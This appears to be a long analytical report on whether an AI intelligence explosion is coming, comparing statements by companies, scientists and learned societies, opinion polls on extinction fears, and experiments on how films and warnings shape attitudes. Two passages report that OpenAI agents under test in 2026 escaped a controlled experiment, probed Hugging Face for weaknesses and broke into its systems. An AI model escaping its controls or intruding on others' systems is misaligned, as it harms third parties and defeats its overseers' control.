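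Ten years earlier, Stone's group had found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Wooldridge's group didn't reverse that finding or forecast an intelligence explosion. It also thought that scaling was running into shortages of data and computing power, and that developers had therefore turned to systems that spend longer reasoning about each problem. The AAAI's doubters could cite this as support, though an enthusiast could reply that progress continued anyway, and that "current approaches" should include whatever the companies are doing now.

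The table puts the main statements together and separates doubt from fear.

| Date | Who | Will it happen? | Is it dangerous? | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | DAIR | Calls such minds imaginary | Existing systems are | Examples of present harm |
| April 2023 | 19 AAAI presidents | No position | Errors, bias, misuse, jobs | Examples of AI in use |
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Conceivable within ten years | Yes | None |
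| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | No position | Extinction is a risk | None |
| July 2023 | British Computer Society | No position | Not an existential threat | None |
| March 2025 | AAAI respondents | 76% doubt that scaling will yield AGI | 70% oppose a halt | Their own judgement |
| June 2025 | Altman | It has started | Yes, but manageable | Scientists' accounts of their productivity |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Possible | Yes, enough for a ban | None |
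| June 2026 | Anthropic | AI already speeds up its own development | Yes | Internal figures |
| September 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and others | Possible | Yes | Preliminary evidence about software |
| October 2026 | Clark | In its early stages | Yes | AI's results in science |

Only two rows in the table contain doubt. DAIR uses the word "imaginary" in one, and the respondents doubt a method in the other. No learned society in the table has published an argument that an intelligence explosion will not happen. The companies have become steadily more confident, while the societies have mostly written about other things.

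### Different meanings

Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things. Altman calls the singularity gentle because he expects people to experience it as a series of manageable changes, each of which soon seems normal, an idea close to Kurzweil's accelerating change. Clark pointed to AI doing science. The September paper made Good's idea measurable by defining it as years of progress in months. A person could accept Clark's facts, agree with the 76 percent about scaling and still think that no explosion in the September paper's sense had begun.

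People also mean different things by "AGI". The contributors to the AAAI's chapter on AGI included Bengio and Peter Norvig of Google, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook. Norvig had argued in a 2023 essay with Blaise Agüera y Arcas that AGI was already here, because language models could do so many different kinds of task. Most of the AAAI respondents evidently meant something more demanding by the term.

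Definitions also determine how much Anthropic's figure proves. Suppose an AI researcher spends 40 percent of her time writing code and the rest choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If a machine wrote all the code instantly, she would finish in 60 percent of the time, working 1.67 times as fast. To work ten times as fast, as in the argument that AI Impacts put to researchers, she would need machines to remove 90 percent of the whole job. If AI writes 80 percent of the code, programmers' work changes a great deal, but research could speed up only fairly modestly.

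This explanation is limited because DAIR and the September authors disagree about whether a dangerous superintelligence is a serious possibility, however carefully they define it.

### What the companies can see

People inside the companies may know more than outsiders. Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected*, a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that private companies make more than 90 percent of advanced models, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increasingly withhold details such as how much data and computing power they used. The AAAI presidents' request for access in 2023 shows that academics already felt this disadvantage. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into another company's servers in July 2026 was still unreleased, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), so outsiders had not been able to test it.

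Yet Hinton and Bengio reached conclusions similar to the companies' from outside them, and Horvitz has worked at Microsoft throughout. About 90 of the AAAI's 475 respondents were in corporate research. Access to unpublished results may make a person more confident about the next model, but it can't show directly what machines will do after they take over research, since nobody has seen that happen.

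People close to the technology can also misjudge it. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 percent faster, but they had been 19 percent slower. Today's tools are far better, so the result can't be used to estimate their effect, but it is a reason to be careful with Altman's report of scientists who say they are two or three times as productive.

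Public measurements provide a partial check on whether improvements in AI are strongly accelerating further improvement. If they were, each year's gain should be larger than the last, as in Chalmers's example of AI-designed processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. It found that from April 2024 the best score rose by about 15 points a year, almost twice as fast as before. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The rate of improvement therefore rose once and then stayed roughly steady.

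The steady pace of progress counts against the claim that a self-sustaining explosion is under way, though less decisively than it seems. Companies have been spending much more each year, and discoveries may be getting harder. Help from AI could be preventing a slowdown, in which case AI's contribution would be growing even though the overall pace is steady. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) concludes that optimists and sceptics about AGI still disagree because nobody has clear evidence to settle the matter. There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that the speed-up now sustains itself.

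### Money

Sceptics often suspect that companies exaggerate the power of their products. TVW summarises a related argument that talk of doomsday could lead to rules which favour technology giants over smaller competitors. OpenAI's 2023 proposal gives that argument some support, because a company that already has lawyers and inspectors can comply with a licensing system more easily than a newcomer. But Altman and his co-authors also asked governments to leave alone projects below the proposal's threshold, and most small competitors would have fallen below it.

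The timing of these warnings is hard to explain by commercial motives alone. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. CBS News reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

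None of these people had a financial reason to repeat the companies' warnings, so their conduct is much better evidence of sincere fear than an executive's signature. It is less informative about the companies' optimistic claim that a singularity will go well if the right people manage it. That claim helps to raise money and recruit staff, and hardly anybody who has left defends it. After world leaders discussed the race at the United Nations, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls for pacing and coordination, but wanted practical solutions rather than general promises (*Statement*, 2026).

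People on the other side have financial interests too. The AAAI presidents asked for money for university research, and LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. DAIR complained that academics largely depended on Silicon Valley. If financial interest can explain hype, warnings and reassurance equally well, it does not predict which one a person will offer, so readers have to look at each person's evidence.

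### Who chooses to work where

People who expect superintelligence soon have a reason to work at the organisations they think will build it. Kokotajlo published a forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, the year before he joined OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who wrote in September 2026 that there was a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, had worked on the subject at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Neither of them began to worry because of unpublished results. This self-selection may partly explain why laboratory staff were less sceptical than academics in the 2025 interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger.

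Selection affects learned societies as well. Many AAAI members built their careers on logic, planning and other methods that language models have displaced. People who left universities for AI companies may have less time to answer a society's questionnaires. Rossi picked her 24 panellists herself, though she described them as a very diverse group.

The best test would be to ask the same people the same question before and after they changed jobs. If their answers moved towards those of their new colleagues, access or money would be the likelier cause, but if they already agreed with those colleagues before the move, selection would be. Nobody seems to have done this. The AAAI could run a simpler test with its existing questionnaire by comparing its corporate and academic respondents on the question about scaling. If about three-quarters of both groups doubted scaling, working in industry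 would explain little of the disagreement on that point, although the sample may contain few people from the frontier laboratories.

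## What opinion polls find about the public's fears

National pollsters don't use the word "singularity" in the questions that come closest to it. They ask whether AI might threaten human survival, whether companies should build superintelligence, whether machines might act on their own, and whether AI is developing too fast. The answers reveal much more about fear than about doubt, because people can tell a pollster that AI worries them without saying what they expect it to do.

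### What pollsters ask in place of the singularity

Pollsters word the survival question in several ways. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how concerned Americans are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Since 2023 the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Neither question specifies how this would happen, so respondents may be thinking of anything from an AI takeover to a terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot's help.

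Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity or about humans using AI to do so. The question about pace is from a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the poll's results. Campaigners and consultancies have paid for several polls about superintelligence.

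Questions that measure doubt are less common. YouGov asks twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, and Our World in Data charts the answers. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a similar question. It estimated that 67 percent of the public thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and only 15 percent thought it not at all likely. This suggests that most Americans did not share the scepticism of the AAAI panel of 2008–2009, at least about how intelligent machines could become.

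Good's argument starts with a machine more intelligent than people, which then designs better machines. None of these questions mentions that second step, so the answers cannot show how many people believe in an intelligence explosion.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled experiment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first. In mid-September, newspapers reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. By then Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown.

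Six national polls between mid-September and mid-October therefore reached a public that had heard a lot about the subject:

| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Adults | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 September | Politico, by Public First | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| 16–18 September | CBS News, by YouGov | 2,051 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
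| Four days to 20 September | Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 | Slowing AI development | Good thing 55%, bad thing 13% |
| 24–27 September | Quinnipiac | 1,202 | Threat to human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 2,140 | Pace of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| 9–13 October | ABC News, Washington Post, by Ipsos | 2,545 | Risk of human extinction | High 33% |

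Many Americans said they feared for human survival, but more of them worried about other dangers. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that most people worried that AI models would act on their own, and that even more worried about misuse.

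In the Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, more people saw a high risk of ordinary dangers from AI than of extinction. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, published by The Pulse of NH, reports that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent a high risk to many jobs, and 62 percent a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. By comparison, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction, so Butler's Victorian worry about growing dependence on machines is evidently more widespread than the fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

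People often hold several of these fears at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll. He brought up *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job, a fear that a poll asking only about survival would miss.

Majorities wanted AI to develop more slowly, but support for a complete halt depended on the alternatives offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that when Politico's pollsters contrasted a pause with continued development, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent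 chose to continue. Some who chose the pause would probably have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered one. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, a view compatible with different policies.

The samples differ in quality. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (November 2026). He included only probability samples, for which pollsters select people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked the same question of a random sample, 3 percent did. YouGov weights its answers to match the population but uses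 an opt-in panel, so its exact percentages deserve less trust than those of Quinnipiac, AP-NORC or the Ipsos poll for ABC News.

### Seventy-three percent or 33 percent

In late September, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. About two weeks later, 33 percent told Ipsos that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Public opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks, so the gap probably reflects differences between the polls.

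Most of the difference probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which covers even remote threats, and the 73 percent includes people who were only somewhat concerned. The Ipsos figure includes only those who called the risk high. The 38 percent who were "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll are a better match for that group, and comparing the two reduces the gap from 40 points to five.

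Suppose Ruth, the retired nurse, thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction. She could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, as most patients would be if a surgeon gave them a 5 percent chance of dying. She could also tell Ipsos that the risk is not high. A newspaper reporting the first poll would then count her among the fearful, and one reporting the second would not, although her opinion was the same in both.

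The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since people can be concerned about an outcome because they think it likely or because it would be terrible. Roser took Quinnipiac's figure to show that 73 percent of Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" includes very small ones, but the figure doesn't show how large people think the risk is.

The choice of answers also affects the results of more general questions. In June 2026 Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37 percent did. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Ipsos gave people no middle answer when it asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42 percent said good. Even so, more people gave negative answers than positive ones in all five surveys that Roser compared, so it is much clearer that American opinion leans negative than how strongly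 it does.

### How answers to the same question have changed

Because wording affects answers so much, only polls that repeat the same question are a good guide to trends. In 2015, Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could threaten the existence of the human race, and 44 percent were very or somewhat worried. When it asked again in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, 55 percent were worried.

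YouGov has repeatedly asked adults how concerned they are about AI causing the end of the human race. On 3 April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 respondents were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43 percent on 20 November of that year and 36 percent in a survey from the end of 2024, which MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes. YouGov (2025) reported 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June. Concern therefore did not rise steadily as AI improved, but fell for more than a year and a half and then returned to about its earlier level.

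By September 2026 the answers had divided along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Other polls that autumn found similar gaps. In an AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. President Trump had called the warnings a hoax, which may have discouraged his supporters from expressing concern, but these polls cannot show whether it did.

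The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew found 37 percent in 2021, but worded the question differently that year, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and giving examples such as recognising speech. Leaving that survey out makes little difference to the trend, because most of the increase came after December 2022.

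Pew conducted its 2026 survey in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so Quinnipiac's polls are a better test of whether the summer's events changed people's minds. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent expected more good. In September, the figures were 53 and 34 percent. With samples of about 1,400 and 1,200 people, a two-point difference could easily be chance. But the question was about daily life, so people could have become more afraid for humanity without changing their answers.

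Reuters/Ipsos polls found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so a three-point rise could be due to chance. Headlines that September about a sudden panic were more accurate about the level of fear than about its growth.

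Fear for jobs has grown more clearly than general concern about AI. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share who expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Over the same two years, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only one point.

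Young people's opinions have changed especially quickly. Gallup (2026) reports that 47 percent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 30 percent in 2023 and 27 percent in 2024. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, also found that concern had increased most among the young. The share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 13 points in two years among those under 30, compared with seven points, to 63 percent, among voters of all ages.

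### Polls about superintelligence and who paid for them

Polling on superintelligence comes largely from organisations with an interest in the results. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a September 2023 poll of 1,118 Americans, in which 63 percent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. YouGov conducted the poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter rules on AI.

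The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and published it in the same month as the Statement on Superintelligence, which it had also organised. It announced that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. That total combines people who would accept superintelligence on those conditions with people who reject it outright. Etzioni's count of the AAAI Fellows had a similar flaw.

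Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications consultancy, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it. Sixty-one percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

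The 61 percent figure comes closest to measuring fear of an AI takeover, because it concerns what would happen after someone built such a machine. A voter could give this answer while doubting that anyone will ever build one. The 58 percent figure is harder to interpret because Bryson Gillette asked about companies, and 74 percent of the people in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some voters may have been objecting to the companies more than to the machine.

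An organisation that pays for a poll can choose favourable questions and decide which results to publicise, so these figures deserve more caution than those of a university or news organisation. But independent pollsters have found similar majorities for slower development and stricter rules, so the figures do not look invented. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Few independent pollsters have asked about a permanent ban, so the commissioned polls provide little reliable evidence of how many people would support one.

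### The public and AI experts

In April 2025 Pew published a comparison of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, whom it had found mainly among the authors and speakers at AI conferences. Both groups answered in the second half of 2024:

| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
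| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public. This may be because they understand the technology better, or because optimists are more likely to enter the field. But more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

Pew's comparison covers everyday life, work and the country, so it doesn't show that experts dismiss the danger to human survival. About half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave extinction or a comparable outcome at least a 10 percent chance. A researcher who gave that answer could still be more excited than concerned about AI if she thought the other possible outcomes were very promising.

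The public and the experts might also give similar answers to Quinnipiac's question, but they differ more at the extreme. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of Americans thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, whereas the median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys never put the chance above 10 percent. Nobody appears to have compared the two groups directly by asking them the same question about survival at the same time.

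### Outside the United States

On 13–15 September 2026, Politico's pollsters questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in the United Kingdom. In several countries, most respondents would accept falling behind in AI if this meant a safer and more responsible approach.

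Opinion about the danger varied only moderately between countries. According to the Ukrainian site Irtafax, between 55 and 65 percent of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12 percent thought this outcome almost certain, five points below the American figure, though the gap could partly reflect how translators rendered "almost certain".

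All six countries are wealthy and Western, and they share many of the same films and news stories. Pew's 2025 international survey covered a more varied group of 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The United States and Italy had the highest figure, 50 percent, and South Korea had the lowest, 16 percent. American polls are therefore a poor guide to how people elsewhere feel about AI. The survey didn't include China. Its questions were about daily life rather than human survival, so it doesn't show whether South Koreans are also less afraid of an AI takeover.

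### How firm these opinions are

Few voters behave as though they think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, a belief that would presumably leave them caring about little else. The Argument, an American political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent placed AI among their two most important issues. At least 21 percent therefore considered extinction likely but did not place AI in their top two.

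There are several possible explanations. Some voters may expect the danger to come after their lifetimes, or think that politicians can do nothing about it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Others may have chosen a plausible answer to a question they had never considered.

Rethink Priorities' survey from April 2023 supports that last explanation. It estimated that 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. In the same month, 46 percent told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 9 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. Many people who tell pollsters they are concerned evidently spend little time worrying, and may think extinction quite unlikely.

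A few results suggest that people do not always think through questions about human extinction. YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about nine possible causes. Forty-four percent considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent said the same about an alien invasion. Seventy percent said it about nuclear weapons, yet in a separate YouGov survey only 41 percent were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so one would expect at least as much concern, but many people probably thought of phones and computers.

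Other evidence suggests people are not simply guessing when they answer. YouGov changed the design of its question about AI and extinction in 2023 and got almost the same result. Familiarity with AI does not seem to remove the fear. In the 2023 survey, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent overall.

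Yet in June 2025, 51 percent of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and only 27 percent expected a negative one. Regular users may both fear AI more and hope for more from it. The AI governance research centre GovAI reviewed British and American polls in *What does the public think about AI* and also found that many people have both positive and negative feelings, which a single question hides if it makes them choose between the two.

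AI may not remain a low priority for voters. In a conversation about The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care more about the issue. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown for years that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

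## Whether stories and expert statements change what people believe

Opinion polls measure people's fears but not what caused them. The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 partly blamed novels and films for such fears, and hoped that scientists could calm people. Researchers can test both ideas by randomly choosing who sees a film, headline or warning, and then comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it.

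### Films and the fear of machines

One such test concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that people got from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test this accusation, as they explain on the politics site Good Authority. They asked people what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinion. They also tested whether the name "killer robots" changed people's answers.

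Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference across the whole sample. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the name did not affect the answers, and concluded that people fear these weapons because the weapons are frightening, not because of the label. When people explained their fears in their own words, most raised moral or tactical objections, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

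Other kinds of wording do change opinions about autonomous weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that public support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Unlike a nickname, which probably tells people nothing new, an argument that a weapon is necessary gives them a reason to change their minds.

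Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen the most science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the questions about films first.

This pattern has several possible explanations. Suppose that 60 of 100 science fiction fans oppose autonomous weapons, compared with 45 of 100 other people. The films may have persuaded the extra 15 fans. Or those 15 may already have distrusted machines and chosen films that suited them. A third possibility is that fans read more about military technology and object to what they learn. The survey results would be the same in all three cases. Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions, so the reminder probably caused the stronger reaction among fans, but they could not control how many films people had watched over the years.

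Most studies of fiction and attitudes to AI cannot show which influenced the other. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a nationally representative online panel to examine how news, science fiction and conversation relate to people's opinions. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, but also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. They may have learned both ideas from the news, or they may have sought out the news because they already had a lot to say about AI.

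An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing which film each participant watches. Appel and his co-authors showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. The robot film gave viewers a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. People with a clearer understanding tended to connect such robots more closely with themselves, and those who did so were more willing to accept them. Only the first finding is a direct effect of the film, since the others are correlations between participants' answers. Still, the results suggest that the film didn't make viewers more afraid of robots. They don't show how *The Terminator* affects its audience, because films about likeable and murderous robots could easily have opposite effects.

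Fiction can evidently change some attitudes. Jones and Paris (2018) found in three experiments that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, although the stories were not about machines (*It's the End of the World and They Know It*). A short experiment that shows people a single film could also miss an effect that builds up over decades of exposure to fiction.

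The British survey behind *Scary Robots* gives a broader picture, though it was not an experiment. Cave and colleagues questioned 1,078 people from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the British population. Each person who had heard of AI read short descriptions of Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears. The figures for the fears were:

| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
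|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation: people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Concern rises only weakly with familiarity, which suggests that people do not mainly worry about the stories they have heard most often. Alienation worried as many people as obsolescence did, although far fewer had heard of it, so many respondents must have found the idea worrying as soon as they read it. Familiarity is more strongly correlated with perceived likelihood than with concern, but this could mean either that people believe what they often hear or that they often talk about what seems plausible.

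The description of an uprising also includes no revolt. A respondent could have thought the scenario likely because computers already beat people at chess and run the stock market, without imagining robots turning on humans.

Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction directly, and two of them named *The Terminator*. A quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. Films may partly explain this, but factories and shops also have robots. Cave and colleagues considered the references to fiction too few to support a conclusion, and recommended interviews about where people get their ideas.

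When someone mentions a film such as *The Terminator*, it is hard to tell whether the film shaped their views. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who brought it up after the AP-NORC poll of 2026, told the Los Angeles Times that the robots "came back and killed everybody", and added that "People relate to that". He did not say that the film had frightened him. He may have mentioned it because everyone would know what he meant, just as people say "Big Brother" when a camera on their own street has made them worry about surveillance.

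There is also little sign that films have the opposite effect of making a real danger look silly, as some people fear. Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they agreed or disagreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Among the 31 percent who disagreed, only 2.9 percent, or about ten people, dismissed the concern as science fiction or blamed films for it. Much more common reasons were that other priorities mattered more (36 percent), that AI would not cause extinction (23 percent) or that it was not yet a threat (22 percent).

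### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, later co-wrote a study of how journalists wrote about AI, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked any hopes or concerns from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs, loss of control and a harmful singularity.

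The newspaper's optimistic articles about AI outnumbered its pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that included worries about losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became rarer.

The number of articles about AI began to rise sharply in late 2009, a few months after the front-page story about the panel's meeting at Asilomar. Fast and Horvitz noted that both the story and the revival of neural networks preceded the increase, but said the cause was unclear. The revival is the more likely explanation for an increase that lasted years, because neural networks kept leading to new products and results for journalists to write about.

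Fast and Horvitz's main example of growing worry about loss of control is the opening of that same 2009 front-page story, which describes computer scientists debating limits on research. The panel was sceptical about a large-scale loss of control, yet Fast and Horvitz use an article about it as evidence of rising fear. Counting how often a newspaper mentions a worry doesn't show whether the newspaper is spreading the worry, reporting it or denying it.

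The trend also depends on only 231 mentions of loss of control over thirty years. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if at least one of the three workers had chosen it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

They then used a program trained on the labelled paragraphs to look for the same trend in Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise in worry about loss of control. This suggests that the trend was not limited to one newspaper. It doesn't show that journalists caused the trend, because Reddit users and journalists may both have been reacting to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, or to the technology itself.

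### Experiments with warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of alarming content with the subtler influence of describing machines as if they were people. The experiment ran between January and May 2026 with Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and answered similar questions again. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, which left 815 people.

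Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems. One version of each explanation described machines in human terms. For example, it said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the plainer version referred to the mechanisms behind the models. A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

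The human terms made little or no difference to people's opinions about losing control of AI, its effect on society or the other subjects. The Doomsday packet changed opinions substantially. Readers' opinions evidently depended much more on what the articles claimed than on whether they described a machine as "thinking". But the packet combined arguments, alarming language and the authority of published writers, so the experiment can't show which of these changed opinions. Participants also answered immediately after reading, and the change may not have lasted.

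A live talk produced a smaller average change. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky on why superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded.

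| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average estimate rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the audience did not change their answer. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, because respondents chose from broad ranges and the median jumps 20 points when the middle person moves up one range.

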